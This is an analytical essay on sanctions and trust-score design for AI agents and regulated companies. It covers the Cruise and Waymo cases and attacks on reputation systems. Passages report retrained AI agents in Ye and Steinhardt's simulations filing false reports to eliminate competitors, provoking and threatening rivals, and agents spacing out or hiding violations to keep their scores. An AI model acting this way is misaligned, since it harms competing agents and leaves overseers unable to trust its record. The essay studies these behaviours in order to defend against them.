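California has sanctioned two driverless-car companies differently. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. The department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It alleged that Cruise had not initially shown officials the footage of the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video. In 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash with federal regulators.

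In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several of the cars had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

Both companies had earlier trouble, so repetition doesn't explain the difference well. Cruise had agreed to halve its San Francisco fleet two months before the suspension, after a collision with a fire engine. Waymo had already paused its freeway rides once in 2026, and several of its cars made the same mistake.

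Harm and concealment could each explain why Cruise faced a broader sanction than Waymo. The Cruise car seriously injured someone, and the reported reasons for restricting Waymo concerned its driving, not its honesty. Two cases can't show which factor mattered more, but concealment gives a regulator a particular reason to impose a broad sanction. California depends on companies' own data to judge whether their cars are safe. If Cruise had withheld footage of one crash, officials would have had to doubt its other reports too, and keeping its cars off certain roads would not have fixed that. Waymo's known fault was mainly a danger on freeways, so a narrow ban could contain it.

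Waymo also had a longer record and more customers. In its own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That safety record is a legitimate reason for leniency. The disruption from stopping half a million weekly rides is a more troubling reason, because it would protect any company that grew large enough.

Under the suspension, Cruise could still test cars with a human safety driver, which is roughly where a new company starts. California therefore moved a company it no longer trusted down to about the level of an unknown one, and Cruise had to satisfy the department before it could move back up.

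### Penalties in AI law

Penalties in AI statutes are graduated to different degrees, mostly by the type or severity of the violation. The table gives the maximum fines under three of these statutes. The EU figures are for large companies, which face the higher of the two amounts.

| Law | First violation | Later violations |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million | $3 million |
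| California's SB 53 | $1 million, depending on severity | The same |
| EU AI Act, banned uses of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | The same |
| EU AI Act, most other duties | €15 million or 3% | The same |
| EU AI Act, misleading the authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | The same |

Only New York sets a higher maximum fine for repeat violations. Both state laws apply their main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, New York's $3 million maximum is about two and a half hours' revenue, which is probably too low to deter a large company by itself. The EU's 3% maximum would be $300 million for the same developer. Since these are maximums, regulators can still start with a low fine and raise it for a repeat offender.

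The EU puts misleading the authorities in its lowest tier, which looks odd beside the Cruise case because such deception can undermine every other part of enforcement. The Act is stricter with developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, who face the 3% maximum for this offence too. It also gives the European Commission something closer to a pyramid for these models. The Commission can begin with talks, accept binding commitments, and ultimately require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

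On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, without first trying milder sanctions. The models returned on July 1. An executive order the same month had called for voluntary testing and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare described the result as licensing in practice. The episode shows that a government can remove a large company's main products at short notice, so the sanctions at the top of the pyramid are not always an empty threat.

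An order like this can make sense as containment if a model poses an immediate and serious danger, but it would be a poor first sanction for a minor breach. To distinguish containment from a sanction, a government should state the risk, the evidence and the conditions for release. The developer then knows what to fix, and outsiders can judge whether the response was proportionate.

### When the sanctioning body is untrustworthy

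A sanctioning body may have its own reasons to be too lenient or too harsh. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models a marketplace that labels sellers good or bad and takes a commission on each sale. Bad sellers take buyers' money and don't deliver. The marketplace earns the same commission on their sales as on good sellers' sales, so it gains by labelling some bad sellers as good. If it mislabels too many, good sellers leave and buyers stop trusting the labels.

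In one of their examples, a good seller earns 0.85 from a sale and a bad one earns 1. The commission is 0.72, so good sellers keep 0.13 and bad ones keep 0.28. To compete, good sellers need to receive the "good" label more than twice as often as bad ones. If the marketplace gives the label to 90% of good sellers, it can also give it to almost 42% of bad sellers before trade collapses. Up to that point, its revenue rises as it mislabels more bad sellers, although buyers and good sellers would be better off with accurate labels.

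Hood proposes that outside issuers give AI agents trust scores. These issuers could face a similar temptation if operators paid them or if they earned money from each transaction. An issuer would have more reason to be accurate if it paid compensation when an agent it rated highly caused a loss.

Public regulators may exaggerate the penalties they can impose, even though they don't earn commissions. The sociologist Keith Hawkins found that British water-pollution inspectors made prosecution sound terrible when the fines were tiny. Ayres and Braithwaite treat this bluff as a useful way to secure compliance. Bluffing also puts the regulator's reputation at risk, because one company that goes to court and pays a trivial fine can teach the whole industry to ignore future warnings.

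A higher authority can sometimes penalise a weak regulator. When a state's enforcement falls below the required level, the EPA's regional offices can carry out inspections or impose sanctions themselves. In 2012 the EPA reviewed Florida's environmental agency and found its penalties for high priority violations inadequate. The review was a mild first sanction, since the EPA criticised the agency without taking over its work. Florida then raised the penalties substantially.

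A national government has no regulator above it, so the checks have to come from courts, legislators, journalists and the public. Tripartism would help if citizens' groups could see the regulator's evidence and bring cases the regulator had dropped. Companies also need protection from officials who use safety powers to punish critics or favour competitors. A right to a prompt appeal before an independent court matters most for severe orders, because a company that wins after a year may already have lost its customers.

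Both kinds of check depend on a record that the sanctioning body can't rewrite. The record should include the cases in which the regulator did nothing as well as those in which it acted, because nobody could tell from a list of penalties alone that the regulator had favoured a company.

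## How agents exploit trust penalties

An agent that can't rewrite its record can still influence what goes into it. It can space out its violations, earn credit on easy work before cheating on something valuable, get a rival penalised, or hide what it did. A heavier penalty makes the first two tactics less useful, but it gives agents more to gain from getting rivals penalised and hiding their own violations.

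### Spacing out violations

In an on-off attack, an agent alternates good conduct with violations to keep its score above the level that triggers a sanction. Suppose the purchasing agent needs a Beta score of 0.7 to keep its payment rights. Over a long record, it can hold that score by completing 3 clean orders for every unauthorised payment at a penalty weight of 1, 24 at a weight of 10, and 47 at a weight of 20. A heavier penalty therefore makes the agent space out its violations but doesn't stop them. Even at a weight of 20, the company would save $470 on the 47 clean orders and lose $500 on the unauthorised payment, a net loss of $30.

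The timing of violations can reveal an on-off attacker. An honest agent's mistakes should have little to do with its current score, while an on-off attacker stops when its score gets close to 0.7 and starts again once the score has recovered. A manager could make the attack harder by keeping the threshold secret, but honest operators would then not know how close they were to losing access. The permanent count of violations in the purchasing agent's ladder also helps, although an honest agent that is used for a long time will build up a count too.

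### Earning trust on small orders

In a value-imbalance attack, an agent behaves well on trivial tasks and cheats on a valuable one, as the sellers of the fake painting on eBay tried to do. An overall average hides this. Suppose the purchasing agent has completed 200 small orders cleanly but made an unauthorised payment on one of its two large orders. Its success rate is 99.5% overall but 50% on large orders, so the manager should look at large orders separately.

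Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *IPEK*, proposes a defence for vehicles that warn each other about hazards. An attacker might report potholes truthfully for weeks and then hide an accident outside a school. Each vehicle that witnesses an event compares other vehicles' reports with what it saw, then updates its trust in them:

after a correct report: new trust = trust + α × (1 − trust)

after a false report: new trust = trust × (1 − β)

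Both rates depend on the severity of the event, S, and how critical its location is, L, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

α = 0.15 × (0.6S + 0.4L)

β = 5 × α × (S + L − S × L) × κ

The term in brackets is high if either the event or the location is critical. The last factor, κ, is at most 1 and reduces the penalty when one of the vehicles was far from the event and may have misperceived it. The table covers a vehicle with a trust score of 0.8 that tells one lie, with κ set to 1.

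| | Trivial event | Critical event |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and location | 0.2 each | 0.9 each |
| Gain rate α | 0.030 | 0.135 |
| Loss rate β | 0.054 | 0.668 |
| Trust after one lie | 0.757 | 0.265 |
| Correct trivial reports needed to recover | 7 | 43 |
| Correct critical reports needed to recover | 2 | 9 |

A vehicle therefore needs about six times as many correct trivial reports to regain the trust lost by lying about a critical event as it does after lying about a trivial one. But the rule doesn't prevent the first betrayal. A new vehicle starts with a trust score of 0.5 and can reach 0.8 with 31 correct reports on trivial events. To stop the first large theft, a manager would also need to limit how much the agent can spend based on trust earned through small orders.

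Scaling by importance helped against the attack it was designed for, in which vehicles lie only about severe events. In Abasıkeleş-Turgut's simulations with 150 vehicles, about a quarter of them attackers, the full system caught 74.5% of the attackers that lied this way, and a version that treated all events alike caught 58.9%. Both were set to expel 2% of honest vehicles by mistake.

Weighting events by importance made the system slightly worse against on-off attackers, which lied for half of every 40-second period regardless of the event. A randomly chosen attacker scored below a randomly chosen honest vehicle 87.6% of the time, compared with 91.3% when the system ignored importance. This makes sense because such an attacker also lies about trivial events, which have little effect on its score under the weighting.

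The defence harms honest vehicles in two ways. A vehicle that misperceives a critical event loses trust that it may take dozens of reports to regain, and a vehicle that only ever sees potholes earns trust slowly. A heavier penalty makes the first problem worse. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut raised the multiplier in β from 5 to 7 without changing the expulsion threshold, the system caught about two more attackers per run and wrongly expelled about 20 more honest vehicles. A lower threshold would have avoided some of these expulsions, but the heavier penalty did not separate attackers from honest vehicles any better.

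### Accusing a rival

False accusations become more profitable as the penalty rises. Suppose a rival agent, run by another operator, competes with the purchasing agent for the company's orders. As calculated earlier, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 lengthens the purchasing agent's recovery from 21 clean orders to 210. If the rival wins one extra order, worth $5 to its operator, for each clean order the purchasing agent needs to recover, a successful false accusation is worth $105 at a weight of 1 and $1,050 at a weight of 10.

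Now suppose that one false accusation in ten succeeds and that each failure costs the accuser $50. On average, the accuser loses about $35 per false accusation under the light penalty and gains $60 under the heavy one. The company could remove the profit by making a failed accusation cost more than about $117, but honest agents might then stop reporting violations they aren't sure of.

A successful false accusation looks like any other violation in the accused agent's log. The log should therefore record who made each accusation and on what evidence. A manager can then check whether an agent mostly accuses its closest competitors and how often those accusations prove true.

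### AI agents that misuse reports

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether AI agents would use false reports in this way. They built three simulated environments, each with its own rules of conduct:

- In the marketing environment, 16 to 64 agents advertise products, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourite post in each round. The rules are based on Meta's advertising policies and ban deceptive claims, among other things.
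- In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The rules, based on OpenAI's policies, cover harmful content, privacy and accuracy.
- In the fishing environment, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each can catch up to 100 per round, and if fewer than 100 fish remain, the fishery collapses. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

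A simulation lasts up to 15 rounds. Any agent can report another for breaking the rules. Under the simplest mechanism, one report removes the accused agent, which earns nothing from then on.

Half of the agents in each simulation were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing, fishing or reporting. They prompted others to win at all costs or to look for ways to remove rivals, and explicitly told some to misuse reports.

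The retrained agents misused reports without anyone telling them to. In the marketing and chatbot environments, their reports were false much more often than good agents' reports, and the simple mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. One marketing agent reasoned that "it's always good to eliminate competition" before reporting the seller of a similar product. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved the same way after the same training. The number of competitors made no clear difference.

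The marketing result is the cleaner evidence. In early trials the chatbots rarely reported anyone, so Ye and Steinhardt reminded all of them to consider their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent deserved a report.

The retrained agents filed mostly accurate reports when fishing. Ye and Steinhardt see this as a sign of strategy, because a fisher benefits most from removing whoever is overfishing, while a marketer benefits from removing any competitor. Catches are also public, so overfishing may be easier to spot than a misleading advert. Agents prompted to win at all costs were far less selective, and filed so many false reports that most of the fishing agents were removed within three rounds.

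### Making accusers accountable

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five ways of handling a report. In all but the simplest, a small language model checks the accused agent's recent actions.

| Mechanism | Effect of a report | Cost of a false report to the accuser |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the accused agent | None |
| Checked | Triggers a check, and removal if it finds a violation | None |
| Backfire | The same | Removal |
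| RepVote | Adds the accuser's reliability to a suspicion score, which triggers a check at 2/3 | Counts as much as one valid report |
| EscRepVote | The same | Counts as much as 3 valid reports, then 6, then 9, and so on |

The last two mechanisms estimate how reliable each accuser is:

reliability = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + penalty)

In RepVote, the penalty is n, the number of false reports. In EscRepVote, it is 3 × (1 + 2 + … + n). A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. One false report lowers its reliability to 1/2 under RepVote and 1/3 under EscRepVote.

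EscRepVote applies a form of asymmetric trust decay to accusers. The strong claim, that betrayed trust ranks below unknown trust, holds for accusers with fewer than six valid reports, because a first false report puts them below a newcomer. Accusers with a longer record still rank level with or above a newcomer after a first false report. The comparison assumes that accusers can't re-register, which the simulations didn't allow.

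The escalating penalty is meant to stop agents from mixing true reports with false ones to keep their influence. Suppose an agent files 300 reports and wants its reliability never to fall below 2/3. It can include up to 100 false reports under RepVote, 42 under a fixed penalty of 3, and 9 under EscRepVote.

Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each mechanism removed rule-breakers without removing innocent agents. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. They tested 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent, with eight runs each. The table gives the results for the retrained agents, chatbots explicitly told to misuse reports, and each mechanism's worst combination.

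| Mechanism | Marketing, retrained | Chatbots, retrained | Fishing, retrained | Chatbots told to misuse reports | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations and never performed close to random. Backfire did best when agents constantly filed false reports, because each failed report removed a bad agent. But it also removed honest agents that made a mistake or that the checking model wrongly contradicted. When marketing agents were told to win at all costs, Backfire and EscRepVote removed about the same share of rule-breakers by the end, but Backfire removed roughly twice the share of innocent agents.

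Under EscRepVote, the checking model also processed less text than under Checked in 8 of the 12 combinations. Across all 12, the amount ranged from 63% to 171% of Checked's. However, EscRepVote sometimes removes bad agents more slowly, because a false report only reduces the accuser's influence, and another agent still has to report the accuser.

The evidence that the penalty should be heavy is weaker. Ye and Steinhardt kept the escalation but changed its starting point from 3 to 1, 5 or 7, with four runs for each of nine combinations. Starting at 3 beat starting at 1 in eight of the nine combinations, often by a small margin. Starting at 5 or at 7 beat starting at 1 in only four. This supports a moderate penalty, but not always making it heavier.

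Escalation also penalises honest agents that report often. If 5% of an agent's reports are mistaken, its reliability falls to about 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. By then it has much less influence than a newcomer, despite having filed 950 valid reports. A designer could let old false reports expire, but this would also let dishonest accusers regain influence.

### When accusers work together

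Reports need checking because reputation alone can't stop false accusations. Konorski's *Trust Dynamics Analysis of CTR Scheme Subversion under Virtual Anonymity* models agents that provide services to each other and report what they received. They meet at random, nobody checks the reports, and a trusted agent's reports carry more weight. An agent that serves others as well as honest agents do, but reports receiving nothing, can keep the highest possible trust score whatever the honest agents do. If such agents, however few, also recognise each other and exchange good service and good ratings, they can always end up ranked above honest agents.

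One defence against false accusations is to compare each witness's ratings with the others'. In Abasıkeleş-Turgut's system, a central authority takes the median of the witnesses' ratings of each vehicle, then gives less weight to witnesses whose ratings are regularly far from it. The simulated attackers gave each other top ratings and honest vehicles the lowest. When they made up about a quarter of vehicles and lied about severe events, the system caught 89.5% of them and wrongly expelled 7.8% of honest vehicles. Without the comparison, it caught 60.3% of attackers and wrongly expelled 43.1% of honest vehicles.

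This defence depends on most witnesses being honest. Attackers can defeat it if they are the majority of those rating a particular vehicle, even when they are a minority of all vehicles. The system became unreliable once attackers made up about a third of the total. At around 40%, it expelled 67.9% of honest vehicles and only 35.1% of attackers, because the median reflected the attackers' ratings. Even with few attackers, an honest witness that detects something the others missed loses credibility for disagreeing with them.

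### Provoking a rival

An agent can also get a rival penalised without lying, by provoking it into behaviour that looks wrong. Suppose a rival sends the purchasing agent hundreds of revised quotes at three in the morning, and the purchasing agent replies to all of them. Software that deducts points for suspicious behaviour would treat the burst of activity as an anomaly and lower the purchasing agent's score. As with false accusations, the rival gains more if the deduction is larger.

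Ye and Steinhardt found rare attempts at provocation. One retrained chatbot privately urged its opponent to say that the US should let in no more immigrants. Other messages threatened competitors or asked agents to report a third party. The researchers did not measure how often these messages worked.

Their mechanisms would handle provocation poorly. The checking model looks at the accused agent's actions and the accuser's stated reason, but not at the messages the accused agent received. If one agent provoked another into a violation and then reported it, the check would find a real violation and remove the provoked agent. The report would count as valid, so the provoker's reliability would rise.

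The manager's log should show what the agent was responding to, because a provoked anomaly typically follows unusual messages from one source. The same source may have messaged several agents before their anomalies. Reading these messages takes time and exposes honest agents' correspondence. If the manager excuses provoked violations too readily, a dishonest agent can arrange a provocation as cover for its own violation.

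A simpler defence is to lower scores only for confirmed violations and to respond to anomalies with closer checking. This removes most of the reward for provoking a harmless anomaly, though a real attack will take longer to affect the score. Even if the score doesn't change, quarantining the purchasing agent for 15 minutes could hand the rival a contract if bidding closes in that time. Requiring approval for each payment would do less damage.

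### Scores that count only detected lies

A trust score can also be too high because most violations go unnoticed. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model a seller of refurbished phones whose buyers rely on a public honesty score. When a phone is defective, the seller either admits it or lies. An admission moves the score towards 1, a detected lie moves it towards 0, and an undetected lie leaves it unchanged. If the seller lies about a constant share of defective phones, u, and buyers detect a share of the lies, γ, the score settles around

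score = (1 − u) / (1 − u + γu)

Suppose the seller has 100 defective phones and lies about 50 of them, and buyers detect 30% of lies. The record then contains 50 admissions and 15 lies, so a seller that is honest half the time scores 0.77.

The seller can exploit this gap. In one of Arcaklioglu and Eksin's examples, 30% of phones are good, buyers detect 30% of lies, and a buyer loses as much from a bad purchase as they gain from a good one. The seller does best by lying about half of the defective phones, which keeps the score at 0.77 and sells about 42% of all phones. A completely honest seller would sell only 30%, and one who always lied would also sell 30% because buyers would stop believing them.

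If buyers knew the detection rate, they could work backwards from 0.77 to the true honesty rate of 0.5. The seller would then gain nothing from managing the score.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin also show that alternating between honesty and lying earns no more than holding the score steady, as long as the score changes slowly and switching costs nothing. A manager who looks only for on-off patterns could therefore miss an agent that cheats at a constant, moderate rate. In their simulations, alternating did earn more when demand was seasonal.

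A designer can correct the score by weighting each detected violation by 1/γ. At a detection rate γ of 30%, the weight is about 3.3, so the 15 detected lies count as 50 and the score falls to 0.5. The extra weight accounts for undetected violations, which is a separate reason for asymmetric trust decay.

Counting each detected violation more than once to correct for undetected ones is unfair if some agents are easier to monitor than others. Suppose two agents each violate on 5% of orders, and the designer counts each detected violation 3.3 times for both. An agent whose log shows every violation would score about 0.85, while one that hides nine out of ten would score about 0.98. False alarms would also count 3.3 times, although they don't represent any undetected violations.

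The manager can estimate the detection rate by thoroughly auditing a random sample of orders and checking what share of the violations ordinary monitoring had already caught. The audits would delay some honest agents' orders but would also show which agents are hardest to monitor.

### Concealment

A harsher penalty gives an agent or its operator more reason to avoid detection. If a violation carries a $1,000 penalty and the chance of detection is 50%, cutting that chance to 25% saves the operator $250 on average. With a $10,000 penalty, it saves $2,500, so the operator can justify spending much more on concealment. If a developer penalises an AI agent only for violations detected in training, the training could favour behaviour that is harder to detect, even if the agent doesn't plan to conceal anything.

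Concealment can cancel out a higher penalty. In the earlier example, a $1,000 penalty was just enough to deter the unauthorised payment at a 50% chance of detection. If the company doubles the penalty and the operator hides violations well enough to halve that chance, each violation still costs $500 on average. The manager now catches half as many violations, and the agent's score looks better.

Smaller penalties for violations that operators report themselves can counter this. Suppose the operator must repay the $500 plus $100 if it reports the payment, or plus $1,000 if the manager discovers it. Reporting costs $600. Hiding the payment costs $750 on average if the chance of detection is 50%, but only $375 if it is 25%. The discount encourages reporting only if the manager is already fairly likely to detect hidden payments.

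A larger penalty for unreported violations can hurt an honest operator that doesn't notice its agent's mistake. The manager should reserve that penalty for cases with evidence that the agent or operator knew about the violation. Random audits make hiding violations less attractive without increasing the penalty for an honest mistake, so they are usually a better first step than a harsher penalty.

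## Avoiding penalties that are too harsh or hit the innocent

When guilty agents are rare, even a good monitor flags mostly innocent ones. Suppose attackers have compromised 10 of a company's 1,000 agents, and a monitor checks one order from each agent. It flags 90% of the compromised agents and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Of the about 29 agents flagged, only 9 are compromised.

False alarms also add up over time. If they are independent, an honest agent has a 64% chance of at least one within 50 orders. In practice, they often share a cause, such as an invoice format that the monitor misreads. The monitor then flags fewer honest agents, but flags the same ones repeatedly.

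A second check that uses different evidence removes most of these errors. If it has the same error rates as the monitor and its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, it would confirm about 8 of the 9 compromised agents and, on average, fewer than one of the 20 honest ones. The purchasing agent's ladder requires this kind of confirmation before any sanction. The drawback is that someone has to review 29 cases, only 9 of which involve compromised agents.

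### What a heavy penalty does to honest agents

Some software lowers an agent's score as soon as a monitor raises a flag. The table shows how this affects honest agents under the Beta formula if 2% of orders trigger a false alarm and each false alarm counts as a violation.

| Penalty weight Ψ | Score after 49 clean orders and one false alarm | Honest agents below a newcomer after 50 orders | Long-run score of an honest agent |
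|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 8% | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 64% | 0.49 |

An honest agent's long-run score is (1 − q) / (1 − q + Ψq), where q is the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 2%, the score falls below a newcomer's 0.5 once Ψ exceeds 49. A typical honest agent with a long record would then rank below one the manager knows nothing about.

This monitor doesn't justify such a weight. A flag multiplies the odds of an agent being compromised by a factor of 45 (90% divided by 2%), but a clean check divides them by 9.8 (98% divided by 10%), so two clean checks outweigh one flag.

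If compromised agents attacked on only 2% of their orders, it would take about 35 clean orders to offset a flag, even though the flag would less than double the odds that the agent is compromised. A Beta score that gave a flag 35 times the weight of a clean order would get that ratio roughly right but fall much too far after a flag. Designers therefore have to check how far a flag lowers the score as well as how many clean orders offset it. DynaTrust had a lower false-alarm rate than immediate isolation, which suggests that gradual scoring can be much gentler on honest agents.

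### When an agent's normal behaviour changes

A monitor that looks for anomalies needs a baseline of normal behaviour. In a *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the researcher Jennifer Tang says that leading companies probably already have such a baseline, but smaller ones often can't afford the monitoring. After detecting an anomaly, a company still has to work out what the agent accessed, changed or exposed, which its logs may not show.

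Baselines are least reliable when an agent's job changes. Suppose the purchasing agent has only bought stationery, and the company asks it to equip a warehouse. It will place larger orders with new suppliers. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of these orders instead of 2%, it will almost certainly raise a false alarm within 50 orders.

The manager could register the new task in advance and compare the agent with others doing similar work. For the first few orders, the manager could check the agent's work more closely instead of letting the score change automatically. A self-adjusting baseline would need less attention, but an attacker could exploit it by changing the agent's behaviour gradually.

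### Reports that exaggerate failure

Bias in the reports themselves can lower trust in every agent. Zhou (2026), in *The Fixed-Point of Distrust*, models people who learn about failures through a channel, such as the news media, that sometimes reports a success as a failure but never the reverse. If the true failure rate is θ and the channel misreports a share ε of successes, everyone comes to believe that the failure rate is

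perceived failure rate = θ + ε(1 − θ)

Neither more reports nor talking to other people corrects the error, because they all rely on the same channel. In Zhou's simulations, average beliefs settled within 0.002 of the value the formula predicted.

Suppose the purchasing agent fails on 1% of its orders, but the company's complaints system also logs 5% of successful orders as failures because of delays caused by the courier. The agent then appears to fail on about 6% of its orders, and only one in six recorded failures is real.

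A penalty weight makes this worse. In Zhou's update rule, extra attention to failures counts one failure as more than one, exactly as a penalty weight does. It therefore makes the final belief more pessimistic, although Zhou claims that it changes only how quickly people reach that belief. With a weight of 10, the purchasing agent's long-run score would be 0.91 with accurate reports and 0.61 with the biased ones.

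The bias affects only agents with a record, so newcomers who start at a fixed trust score of 0.5 gain on every experienced agent without doing anything. The manager can correct for this by auditing a sample of recorded failures to estimate what share are real.

### Punishment in games with mistakes

Game theorists have studied similar errors in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Under a grim trigger, where one defection ends cooperation for good, cooperation would last about 50 rounds on average if accidental defections occurred in 2% of rounds. Two players who both want to cooperate and meet 1,000 times would therefore do so in only about 5% of rounds.

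One solution is to make the punishment temporary. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members can see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean a member has secretly produced more than agreed, or only that demand is weak. When the price falls below a set level, all members raise their output for a fixed time and then go back to colluding.

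In this equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war punishes innocent firms. The firms still start price wars because cheating would be profitable if low prices didn't trigger them. The harm depends on how long each price war lasts. If false alarms start one in 2% of cooperative periods, the firms spend 9% of their time in price wars when each lasts 5 periods, and half their time when each lasts 50. A manager has less reason to accept this harm, because a company can usually investigate an order, while the firms in the cartel can't inspect each other's output.

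In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested how people handle such mistakes. 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8. After each round, the game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing. In the main conditions, the computer reversed each player's choice with a probability of 1 in 8. Players saw what their partner had done but not what the partner had intended.

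The possibility of errors made players more patient. When cooperation gave the partner 8 points, they kept cooperating after a first defection 42% of the time without errors, 77% at an error rate of 1 in 16, and 66% at 1 in 8. Players who had stopped cooperating were also more willing to start again when errors were possible.

The researchers then estimated how many players used each strategy and simulated what each strategy would earn against that mix. The table gives the results for an error rate of 1 in 8, by how many points cooperation gave the partner.

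| Strategy | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Stop cooperating for good after one defection | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Stop for good after three rounds in a row with a defection | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Retaliate once after every defection | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Retaliate once after two defections in a row | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |

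When cooperation was worth 8 points, the strategy that punished forever after a single defection earned 19% less than the best strategy in the table. Players could avoid most of that loss either by waiting longer before punishing or by punishing briefly, and doing both added little. Waiting longer was a mistake when cooperation was worth only 3 points, because so many players defected anyway.

Lenient strategies can also be exploited. A player who alternated between defecting and cooperating would never provoke retaliation from a partner who waits for two defections in a row. This is the simplest form of the on-off attack. Hardly anyone in the experiment tried it, but an AI agent that optimises its earnings might. The possible loss in each round was also small, so the results support patience with a $20 overpayment much more than with a $50,000 one. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*,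 an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the experiment, from 2016.

### How many black marks to allow

*Variable temptations and black mark reputations* (Aperjis, Zeckhauser and Miao, 2014) offers a way to decide how many betrayals to tolerate. In each round of its model, a truster decides whether to trust an agent. If the trusted agent is honest, both earn 1 point. If it betrays the truster, the truster loses 1 point and the agent earns 1 point plus a bonus, called the temptation, which varies from round to round and which only the agent can see. Each recorded betrayal is a black mark. Trusters trust the agent until it reaches a cutoff number of marks, then never trust it again.

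An agent behaves better as it gets closer to the cutoff, because it has fewer marks left and will use one only for a large temptation. In one of the paper's examples, temptations are spread evenly between 0 and 30 points, the record is accurate, and an agent stays for 50 rounds on average. The paper's formulas give the following chances that an agent is honest.

| Black marks so far | Cutoff of 3 | Cutoff of 10 |
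|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 52% |
| 1 | 82% | 54% |
| 2 | 100% | 56% |
| 8 | – | 82% |
| 9 | – | 100% |

Ten is the highest cutoff that works here. With a cutoff of 11, a new agent would betray more than half the time, and nobody would gain by trusting it.

In this model, an agent that has betrayed trust twice is safer than a newcomer, which is the opposite of the strong claim. But the model assumes all agents are alike. If some are more dishonest than others, black marks help identify them, and an agent with two marks may be worse than average even though it is behaving better than it used to. Aperjis and colleagues cite evidence from eBay, where the time between a seller's first and second negative ratings tended to be shorter than the time from the seller's start to the first.

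The best cutoff depends on how large the temptations are, how long agents stay and how accurate the record is. In another example, agents stay for 20 rounds on average, and the record misses 10% of betrayals and wrongly marks 1% of honest acts. When temptations go up to 10 points, trusters do best with a cutoff of one, while agents prefer four. When they go up to 20, trusters do best with two, and at around 50 to 80, both sides prefer three. A low cutoff improves conduct but removes agents sooner, so trusters more often meet one that they can't trust.

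Trust becomes impossible when the record wrongly marks too many honest acts. In the first example, no cutoff works once 23% of honest acts are wrongly marked. Aperjis and colleagues also tried erasing marks at random, but in all their examples trusters and agents could do better with a higher cutoff instead.

A cutoff on lifetime marks doesn't suit long-running agents. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) point out in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* that almost everyone who lives long enough will exceed any fixed limit by accident. If 2% of orders raised false alarms and a company excluded agents at their third mark, it would exclude 8% of honest agents within 50 orders, 76% within 200 and nearly all within 500. The purchasing agent's ladder avoids this by counting only violations within a window of 50 orders.

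The basic record in Clark and colleagues' model also counts every refusal to cooperate, even with a partner that has a bad record. Players therefore damage their own records by shunning bad partners. A scoring system for AI agents could make the same mistake if it logged a refused deal as a failed interaction, so the log should include the reason for the refusal.

### Agents that cannot earn their way back

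An excluded agent can't complete the clean orders that would raise its score. It also has no later conduct from which the manager could learn that the exclusion was a mistake. If a company excluded agents at the first flag, and false alarms occurred on 2% of orders, it would exclude half of its honest agents within about 34 orders each, and its records wouldn't show the error.

The low earnings of the most suspicious model in Chen's games suggest that too much suspicion does damage even when no agent is excluded. But close checking at least produces evidence about the agent. So when a flag is doubtful, the manager should prefer supervised orders to a suspension if the agent can do little harm under supervision.

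If a suspension is necessary, it doesn't have to be permanent to deter. Aperjis and colleagues derive the shortest exclusion after each black mark that makes an agent honest at least half the time. Five rounds are enough if temptations are at most 30 points, agents stay for 50 rounds on average, and the record is as accurate as the monitor at the start of this section. Better detection allows shorter suspensions, since the minimum would rise to nine rounds if the monitor caught only half of betrayals.

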